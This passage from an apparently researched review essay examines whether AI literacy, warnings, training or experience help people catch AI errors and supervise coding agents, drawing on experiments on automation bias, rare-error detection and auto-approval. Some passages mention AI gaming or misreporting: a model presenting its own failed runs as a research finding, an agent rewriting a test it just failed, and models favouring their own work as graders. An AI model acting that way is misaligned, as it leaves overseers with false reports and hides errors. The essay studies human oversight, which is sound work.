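The gain in self-rated literacy did not explain the change in behaviour. Among people who had received the same lesson, those who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade. Knowledge may still have mattered, because self-ratings are a very poor guide to what people know about AI. The lesson also included examples of manipulation and had people produce persuasive messages, so they may have learned more about persuasion than about AI.

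A lesson can discourage riskier uses of AI without discouraging safer ones. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested two lessons on asking ChatGPT health questions, an animation and a set of images, with Australian adults who had no university education. Both lessons made people less inclined to ask the riskier questions but not the safer ones. The trial measured only what people intended to do, and choosing when to use AI is a different skill from checking its answers.

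### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A few minutes of teaching may not be enough, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested physicians who had received 20 hours. All 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

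Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap in getting the main diagnosis right was 18 points. Both gaps are averages over all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained errors, the losses in those cases were about 28 and 37 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss may have been greater among those who read the bad advice.

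So 20 hours were not enough to prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because there was no untrained group. The benefit of training would be

protection = loss from flawed advice without training − loss from flawed advice with training

Qazi and colleagues measured the loss only among trained physicians, who lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, the course was very useful. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 5, it did harm. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial, also recruited only physicians with AI training, 60 of them, so it can't show how untrained physicians compare.

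### Warnings and calls for distrust

A warning is much easier to give than a course, and in some experiments it works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people sort images of tissue samples by whether the patient had an invented disease. They did this 60 times with suggestions from an AI that made systematic mistakes, then 25 times alone. The 25 unaided trials tested whether people had learned to repeat the AI's mistakes.

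In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, the first group followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the bias that people picked up. By the end, 93% of the warned group said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. The third experiment added people who worked without AI, and they made fewer errors than the group with AI and a warning, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

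*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports the experiments mentioned earlier in which calls for scepticism did not help. Across four experiments, 131 people sorted geometric shapes into two types or decided whether images were real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and the end, but in between its accuracy fell in steps to 45%. The researchers encouraged one group to be cautious, to trust their intuition about errors and to decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

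| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | about 1.17 | about 0.49 |
| Distrust | 55.8% | 14.9% | about 1.19 | about 0.45 |

The instruction barely changed sensitivity or the criterion. Peters and Scharlau also compared how well each person sorted the images with and without advice. Correct advice helped the distrust group slightly less, and any protection the instruction gave against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero.

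Warnings may have had a larger effect in Vicente and Matute's experiments because the unwarned groups were not told that the AI might make errors. Peters and Scharlau's neutral group had read that it might make some, so their comparison was between a mild warning and a stronger one.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Vicente and Matute used a kind of task that people in their earlier research had done well without help. Peters and Scharlau's participants sorted the images alone with a d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct. A warning is most useful to people who already have a good answer and only need a reason to prefer it to the AI's, so the Estonian students, whose own answers were little better than guesses, had the least to gain.

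Disclaimers on a chatbot's answers have similarly mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The study tested a disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that left the answer implicit. These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people use less of the advice overall, including the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions.

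### Experiencing errors and answering first

People can also learn about a system's errors by experiencing them. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which trainees in simulated process control saw the automated aid fail during training. They later relied on it less and checked it more. This is useful if the aid keeps failing, but trainees who only learned to expect failure would also reject more good advice.

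In their own experiment, Kupfer and colleagues told some participants that errors were possible, without letting them experience any, before they used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. Those participants checked the applicants' details more thoroughly and rated their own decisions more highly. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is again a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

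Kupfer and colleagues also describe an older flight-simulator study in which some participants learned what automation bias is and were encouraged to verify the system's output. They did better than a control group and better than people who were only prompted to verify. This is the clearest evidence here that people do better when they understand the problem than when they are only told to check, though the study tested cockpit automation rather than a modern language model.

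An employer can also change the order of the work instead of teaching people about AI. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers in China. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded its own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

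When the advice was misleading, the group that answered first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. When the advice was good, its odds were about 18% lower, though chance could explain the difference. Yan's 95% interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so the drop could also be real, and it would matter more with an AI that rarely misleads. The result also depends on whether an expert panel picked the best plan for each scenario. Still, the benefit compares well in size with any in the studies of lessons, and it required no teaching about AI.

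### A trial that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would randomly assign working overseers to a general course on AI, an equally long course on another subject, a short warning, or practice with feedback at finding errors in the system they will oversee. Comparing the AI course with the unrelated course would show how much of any benefit comes from attention and effort. Comparing it with the warning would show whether the course achieves anything that a short warning does not.

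All participants would take tests of AI knowledge and of the task itself before and after the teaching. They would then review a mixture of right and wrong output, with errors about as rare as they are at work. The researchers would commit in advance to reporting d′ and c separately and to analysing everyone they had assigned, including those who skimmed the material. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which may have removed the least attentive people from only one group.

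Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If a course raised d′ by as much as the French workshop seemed to, about 0.27 of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 215 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Giving each person more cases would make d′ less noisy, so the trial would need fewer people. It would need more if it assigned whole classes or hospital departments to each condition, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another.

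The researchers should also repeat the test months later, once with the original AI system and once with an unfamiliar one. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and most of the other experiments tested people in the same session as the lesson or warning. If the general course raised d′ on the unfamiliar system and practice with the original system did not, that would be a good reason to teach overseers about AI in general.

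## Does general AI knowledge help people spot subtle errors in capable systems?

A lesson that helps people catch a chatbot's mistakes in a school exercise may not help them with a system that rarely makes those kinds of mistakes. As AI systems improve, obvious errors tend to disappear first, so a growing share of the remaining errors are subtle. A subtle error looks right to a competent reader and lacks familiar signs of a mistake, such as an invented reference.

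Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Anyone who looked up the cases would have caught the errors, so they weren't subtle in this sense. A subtle error would be to cite a real case and quote it accurately, but overstate what the court decided.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a subtle error by a recent system. The research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work, including a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set the experiment's token budget (the limit on how much text a model may generate) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have seen a plausible result backed by real data.

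Someone who had run such experiments would probably have suspected the token budget, but a general AI literacy course is unlikely to mention token budgets. A careful chemist might also have found the fault by opening a few of the failed runs and asking why they were blank. Because the task was AI research, we can't use this example to separate the effect of AI expertise from that of task expertise.

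A second example depends on knowledge of literature. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and asked it to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the result with help from other AI systems and reports no major errors in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). But he says that when the model explained why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it gave confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them. Mollick writes that the gaps in the model's abilities are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one user's impression, but if it is right, much of what people learned about AI mistakes in 2023 or 2024 applies to a shrinking share of them.

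### Near and far transfer

Transfer is using something learned in one setting to perform better in another. It is near when the settings are alike and far when they differ. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attribute the lack of progress to researchers comparing studies without specifying how the settings differed. They propose nine dimensions of transfer, six of which concern context. The table applies those six to a course on how chatbots go wrong.

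| Dimension | Nearer transfer | Farther transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another chatbot answer on the same school subject | A brain scan marked by a diagnostic tool |
| Physical setting | The same classroom | A hospital reading room |
| Time | The same day | A year later |
| Purpose | Another exercise | A patient's diagnosis |
| Social setting | The same small group | Alone, with a queue of cases |
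| Modality | Another multiple-choice question | A dictated report |

A hospital that sends its radiologists on a general AI course is counting on far transfer in almost every row of the table. The French workshop required much less transfer, because participants only had to apply what they learned to another school exercise two days later.

The other three dimensions are what people learn, what kind of improvement the researcher looks for, and how much the learner has to remember unaided. The last matters a great deal for subtle errors. Participants in an experiment on AI advice usually know to question the advice, but an overseer at work has to remember the lesson unprompted, when nothing looks wrong.

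Courses also face a trade-off between general and specific lessons. The lesson that fluent text can be false applies to every language model, but it is equally true of every sentence a model writes, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which to check first. Knowing that a particular model treats its own failed runs as findings gives the reviewer a much better idea of where to look, but only while the model still does this.

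Barnett and Ceci think it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, and the same caution applies to AI knowledge. Such knowledge may still help people spot new errors, even though a four-minute text in Estonia failed to do so. But a successful workshop doesn't show that what people learned there will help them spot errors involving a brain scan.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

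Perhaps overseers could learn to sense subtle errors through long practice, as an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly described two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues go with certain outcomes, and people must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Chess meets both conditions, unlike stock picking. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that the conditions hold.

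People overseeing AI sometimes get prompt feedback. If generated code crashes, the programmer knows within seconds. Feedback on subtle errors, however, comes late or never. For example, a lawyer may not learn that an AI overstated a legal precedent until the other side's lawyer reads the cited judgment.

Even good feedback would give an overseer few examples to learn from. Suppose she checks 20 outputs a day, one in 100 is wrong, and her employer switches to a new model after 60 working days. She would see 1,200 outputs, 12 of them wrong. If she catches 60% of the errors, she has about seven examples. If those are of four or five different kinds, she has seen each kind once or twice before the model changes.

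Whether the cues stay regular from one model to the next is harder to say. Epoch AI's grading gives some idea of how quickly things move. On 26 October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Three weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported results for their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An overseer who went by October's grades, or by the index, would have expected the two new models to need about equally careful checking. (The tasks in the two rounds may have differed somewhat, so the 17 points are a better guide to the gap between the new models than to the change since October.)

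When Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, they found a difference that the benchmarks had not shown. This supports expert human judgement, but it is weak evidence that general AI knowledge helps people spot errors. The graders knew the work thoroughly, knew a lot about AI, and had explicit criteria, and any of these could explain why they saw the difference. Low grades can also reflect cluttered charts or dull ideas, not just errors. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how many subtle errors the graders missed.

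Having another AI do the grading would not obviously be safer. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Recognising AI-written text

Experience with AI does seem to produce excellent judgement in one task, detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written, and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The table shows results for the first 60 articles, with d′ calculated from the group averages.

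| Readers | AI articles recognised | Human articles mistaken for AI | d′ | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used AI for writing | 56.7% | about 52% | about 0.1 | 4.03 |
| Five who often used AI for writing | 92.7% | 3.3% | about 3.3 | 4.39 |

The frequent users had no training for the task and no feedback during it. Over five rounds, which included paraphrased articles and articles from other models, their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The frequent users' d′ of 3.3 is far higher than any in the experiments on catching AI errors. Readers who seldom used AI did little better than chance but were almost as confident as the frequent users.

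The five readers were a small, non-random sample of frequent users. After one reader in a pilot group did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They used AI for work such as editing and copywriting, so some of their skill may have come from years of attention to prose.

Still, the result fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. The cues were regular. The frequent users noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial", along with formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also got feedback through ordinary work. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph knows it is AI-written, so these users saw thousands of correctly labelled examples without extra effort.

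Years of use may teach a copywriter to recognise a chatbot's style but very little about its errors, because she knows which paragraphs the chatbot wrote but not which sentences are false. Style also runs through a whole article, while a mistake may be in a single figure. An overseer already knows that the AI produced everything she is reviewing. If its right and wrong answers have the same style, recognising that style does not help her tell them apart (d′ = 0).

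The experiment also shows that knowledge of a model can go out of date. One of the five readers recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When OpenAI released o1-Pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, this reader recognised only 17% of its articles, and none of those it wrote when instructed to sound more human. Russell and colleagues think the reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another reader, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, recognised 80% of Claude's articles but mistook 30% of the human-written ones for AI.

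The others did well, including three more who had never used Claude. Most of these readers could therefore apply their knowledge of one model to others, and those who relied on a single kind of cue were the most likely to fail. The majority vote hid these individual failures because it still identified 97% of o1-Pro's articles. Where one person checks the AI's work alone, such as a hospital with one radiologist on duty, there is no majority vote to correct that person's mistakes.

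### When errors are rare

A better AI system gives its overseer fewer errors to find, which makes each of her objections less likely to be right. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the chance that a flagged output really contains an error is

Pr(error given a flag) = (H × p) ÷ [H × p + FA × (1 − p)]

Reviewer B in the first section caught 60% of errors and flagged 5% of correct outputs. The table shows what that reviewer would do with 1,000 outputs from a poor system and from a good one.

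| | One output in 5 wrong | One output in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 200 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 6 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 40 | about 50 |
| Flags that are justified | 75% | about 11% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in both columns. With the better system, though, eight in nine flags are false alarms, and colleagues who handle the flags may stop taking them seriously. To bring the share of correct flags back to 75% while still catching 60% of errors, the reviewer would have to flag only about 0.2% of correct outputs, which requires a d′ of about 3.1 instead of 1.9.

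An overseer who can't become more skilled can instead object less readily. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal threshold for objecting, β\*, rises from 4 to 99. Under the standard model, Reviewer B would then catch only about 7% of the errors. So an overseer who lets nearly everything through may be responding sensibly to a good system when the stakes are low. Keeping the old threshold makes sense only if a missed error does about 26 times as much harm as a false alarm, as a missed brain bleed might.

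Knowing how often this system fails on this kind of case would help her choose a threshold. General AI knowledge could mislead her if a course full of striking failures left her thinking they are common.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that she stays as alert as before. Research on visual search shows that people looking for a target, such as a weapon in a picture of luggage, miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Task expertise doesn't prevent this. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and it has been hard to reduce.

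Researchers offer at least two explanations for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in criterion, meaning people need stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. Neither explanation involves a lack of knowledge, so a course on how AI works seems unlikely to help much with either.

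Practice with feedback may help more than general AI knowledge. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and slowing them down. Detection improved only with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people needed less evidence to report a target. An employer who plants errors in ordinary work is doing something similar and should expect more false alarms too.

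These experiments may understate how hard it is to find subtle errors. A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like on an X-ray, but a reviewer often doesn't know what kind of error to look for.

### When people see a model's best answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can correct a model that is usually better than they are. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered them. On the 952 questions in the main analysis, the model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the people.

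The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The best rule Xu and colleagues found used the stated confidence of both the people and the model. It reached 69.3% accuracy, hardly better than the model alone.

These figures also cast doubt on the assumption, used to argue for task expertise, that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The majority vote was right on about 60% of the questions the model answered correctly, but on only about 29% of those it got wrong. The questions the model got wrong were mostly hard for people too, so an independent opinion was less reliable when the model needed correcting.

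Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from questions where the model was right, on which accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points (p = .006). Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = .213).

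The model was right on about 46 of these questions and wrong on about 76, so the gains amount to roughly eight extra correct answers where it was right and four where it was wrong. With numbers this small, the help could have had some real benefit where the model was wrong. But people in the experiment got no reliable help with the model's errors, even though they saw two candidate answers and an argument for each. Some passed over the right answer on the screen because they fixed on the model's first suggestion and discounted its second.

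Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about those on which the model was unsure. It didn't produce the same imbalance. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers, but their own description of the method says participants did see them. The method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't help on deception tasks. In those tasks, the model's smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

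When people noticed something that the model missed, everyday knowledge, which AI literacy tests don't measure, seems to have helped them more than AI knowledge. In one set of deception tasks, people recognised attempts at manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. In another, people noticed warning signs familiar from ordinary fraud.

Xu and colleagues did not measure what participants knew about AI, so their results can't show whether better-informed people would have done better. The participants were also laypeople, and specialists might have caught more errors. However, Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. GPT-5-mini is also well behind the best models of late 2026. The two-answer experiment used questions on which the model had low confidence and was usually wrong, so it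 did not test the hardest case for an overseer, which is a rare error made with high confidence.

### How long knowledge of failure patterns lasts

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI literacy scores predict how well people find subtle errors in the output of 2026 models. Among the closest studies, Puppart and Aru's students and Fernandes and colleagues' participants worked with GPT-4o, an older model. Leffrang and colleagues used an AI literacy test, but the code with the invented column names failed as soon as someone ran it, which made the error easier to find. Lau and colleagues' fact-checking study measured people's knowledge of AI less than their disposition to check.

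Without such a test, the best argument for AI knowledge is that reviewers can't check everything, and it helps them choose what to check. Suppose a model writes a report that rests on 20 steps, one of which is wrong, and the reviewer has time to check five. If she picks them at random, she has a 25% chance of checking the faulty step. If she knows how the model tends to fail and picks five steps where 60% of its errors occur, her chance rises to 60%. She also needs task expertise to recognise the error when she checks that step.

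Her knowledge can also become dated. Suppose the next model no longer has most of those weaknesses, and only 10% of its errors occur in the five steps she has learned to check. If she keeps checking those steps, she finds the faulty one 10% of the time, which is worse than if she picked steps at random. Fewer errors may still get past her in total because the new model makes fewer of them, but her knowledge no longer helps reduce that number.

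AI literacy tests are poorly suited to detecting this kind of decline. GLAT and Hornberger and colleagues' test both contain questions that newer systems have made out of date, so a person can score well by knowing facts about models that few people still use. A test of current failure patterns would have to change with each major model, and so would the teaching. An employer's annual course could be several models out of date by the end of the year. A one-page note on how a new model fails, with a few real examples, could reach overseers on the day they start using the model.

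## Do experienced users supervise AI agents better?

AI agents need a different kind of oversight from AI systems that only answer questions. An agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it may delete a file or send an email before anyone reads its report. Most of the evidence on experienced supervisors comes from programmers, who took up agents early. Experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners, but there is very little evidence that they catch more mistakes.

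### From checking answers to supervising actions

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records from a shop's database and prevent new ones. She has at least five kinds of decisions to make.

| Decision | Good supervision in this task | A costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions | Letting the agent change a copy of the database but only read the live one | Giving it full access to the live database to save time |
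| Approving the plan | Asking how the agent will recognise a duplicate | Accepting "same email address", which merges couples who share one |
| Watching the run | Noticing that the agent is rewriting a test it has just failed | Reading only its progress summaries |
| Intervening | Stopping the agent before it deletes live records | Stopping it a minute later |
| Verifying the result | Checking that the tests ran and that every order still belongs to the right customer | Taking "all tests passed" as proof |

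Only the last decision is much like checking an answer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways such work goes wrong, explains why the others are harder. An agent keeps working without a person's input at every step, which leaves fewer chances to step in before an action takes effect. An unnoticed error can also spread into later actions. If the agent wrongly merges two customers' records, for instance, it may then send one of them the other's invoices.

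Long runs also multiply the chances of a miss. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, h the chance that the supervisor stops a harmful action in time, and n the number of actions, then

chance that at least one harmful action gets through = 1 − [1 − p(1 − h)]^n

Take Reviewer B from the first section, who caught 60% of errors and flagged 5% of correct outputs. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 33% chance that at least one gets past B. If half of B's catches come too late to prevent the harm, the chance is about 50%. B would also interrupt about five harmless actions in every run. (The formula treats errors as independent. If they come in clusters, fewer runs go wrong, but those runs go wrong more badly.)

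A person can know a fair amount about AI without having made any of these decisions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) recruited 20 students who had all used ChatGPT but never an agent that could send emails, write files and run commands by itself. The researchers describe them as "AI-literate but new to agentic delegation".

### What experienced developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. Most had seven or more years of programming experience, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight:

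- A priori control: before giving the agent a task, they limit what it can do, for example by listing things it must never delete.
- Co-planning: they draft a plan with the agent and divide the work into small pieces that they can test separately.
- Real-time monitoring: they follow the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and pause or stop it.
- Post hoc review: they read and test the finished code and ask for corrections.

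Developers had difficulty with each form of oversight. They felt they had little control over how an agent worked, and one used an agent that another team had configured. When planning, they couldn't always tell how much detail the agent needed. They rarely monitored agents live, partly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. One developer who caught an agent going wrong tried to correct it without success, and had to stop it and start again. Reviewing the code took effort because they hadn't written it, and every correction could change something they had already checked.

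To save time in review, the developers relied on four rules of thumb. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code that passed its tests was correct, that a quick look would reveal any problems, and that they could reasonably trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. In the customer-records task, the rule about tests would fail if no test included a couple who shared an email address.

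The fourth rule is the most worrying because it leads people to check least in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Experience with agents did not make up for missing task expertise here, and it may even have made the gap easier to ignore.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these rules as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could check in full. That seems fair, but interviews can't measure how many errors the rules let through. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and people now give agents much longer tasks, so skipping live monitoring is riskier.

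Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. The researchers revised Thomas Sheridan's five-stage model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots into one with seven stages. A developer plans, monitors the agent or waits, and reviews the result. If something is wrong, she either instructs the agent again and returns to monitoring, or fixes the code by hand and returns to review. Sometimes she also updates the agent's standing instructions for future tasks.

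Waiting is a separate stage because developers often left the agent to work. One developer used the time to plan another agent's task, and a second developer sometimes watched YouTube. Park and colleagues found a similar emphasis in Reddit discussions. Of the 1,114 passages about supervision they marked in the first 30 threads they coded, 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring.

The Reddit discussions also show developers shifting effort from supervising the agent as it works to planning and automated checks. Some wrote very detailed plans, including lists of what the agent must not touch. Others had a different company's model review the agent's code, or set up a test to run automatically after each edit. A developer who has done this well may have little reason to intervene later, so counting only her interventions could make her look careless. Park and colleagues did not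 test which of these practices prevent errors.

Experienced users are aware of the risks. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their understanding of their own code, and 10 about security flaws. Yet 11 wanted the agent to consult them only at important milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey did not test whether these engineers could find subtle bugs.

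### Two readings of the usage logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of how supervision changes with experience, uses records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. According to the industry site Blockchain News, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

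The favourable interpretation is that experienced users have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving routine steps one by one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes them as letting the agent run and "intervening only when needed".

The rise in automatic approval could also reflect growing complacency. People have less and less reason to check an agent that usually succeeds, so they may stop watching and interrupt only when a problem is obvious or they change their minds about the task. This would be a form of automation bias.

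The logs don't show which of these readings is correct because they don't record which actions were harmful. Suppose two users each supervise 100 turns, 10 of which contain a harmful action, and each user interrupts nine times.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted, of 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful turns interrupted, of 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Harmless turns interrupted, of 90 | 2 | 8 |
| d′ | about 2.5 | about 0.1 |

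Users A and B both have an interruption rate of 9%, but A is an excellent supervisor and B barely does better than chance. To tell the two users apart, someone would have to go through the turns and identify the harmful ones.

Even the rise in interruptions may not mean closer attention. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so she has less need to interrupt. Turns may also contain more actions when approval is automatic. If the average turn grew from 10 actions to 20 while the interruption rate rose from 5% to 9% of turns, interruptions per 100 actions would fall slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45.

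The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent, or had an accident with it, may have stopped using it long before. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the change in automatic approval may be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

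Records of code review suggest that people may check AI agents' work less closely as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The average reviewer's approval rate for the agents' code rose from 30.5% in the earlier period to 36.6% in the later one. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The average number of comments on particular lines of the agents' code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

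Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments suggests habituation, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But fewer comments don't show that reviewers inspected the code less closely. Reviewers comment largely on faults, so better code would draw fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

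### How much manual approval achieves

Whether users who turn on automatic approval are complacent also depends on how much safety they lose by doing so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests they lose little. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A user who stops approving individual actions and reads plans carefully may therefore be using her time better.

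Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval request, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

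Anthropic was making auto mode its default when it published these results, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also had less to lose than they would on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous. The fall over a session is consistent with complacency, but a long session is different from months of experience, and testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Anthropic reports no comparison of experienced and inexperienced testers.

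Automatic approval, a rough sign of experience in the earlier data, will be a poor one from now on. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, so beginners on those plans start with automatic approval instead of moving to it as they gain experience.

Hedwig, the agent that Shukla and colleagues built after their survey, learns from a developer's decisions when to ask for permission. If she approves several changes to one file, for example, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about that file again. This saves time if she read the changes, but if she approved them out of habit, Hedwig would still treat her approvals as evidence that the changes were safe.

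### Experiments with planted defects and actions

*Looks Fine to Me*, the test with silent defects in an agent's code, comes closest to answering the question. The defects passed the checks supplied with each task, and participants fixed 28 of the 71 they faced. The success rate was 17% among self-rated beginners in Python, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. Success had a correlation of .34 with programming skill but no detectable relationship with experience using agents (p > .48).

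This only weakly supports the view that task expertise matters more than familiarity with AI. With 36 people, a p-value above .48 implies a correlation of no more than about .12 in the sample, and the 95% interval around .12 runs from roughly −.22 to .43. Experience with agents could therefore matter as much as programming skill appeared to. The sample also included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

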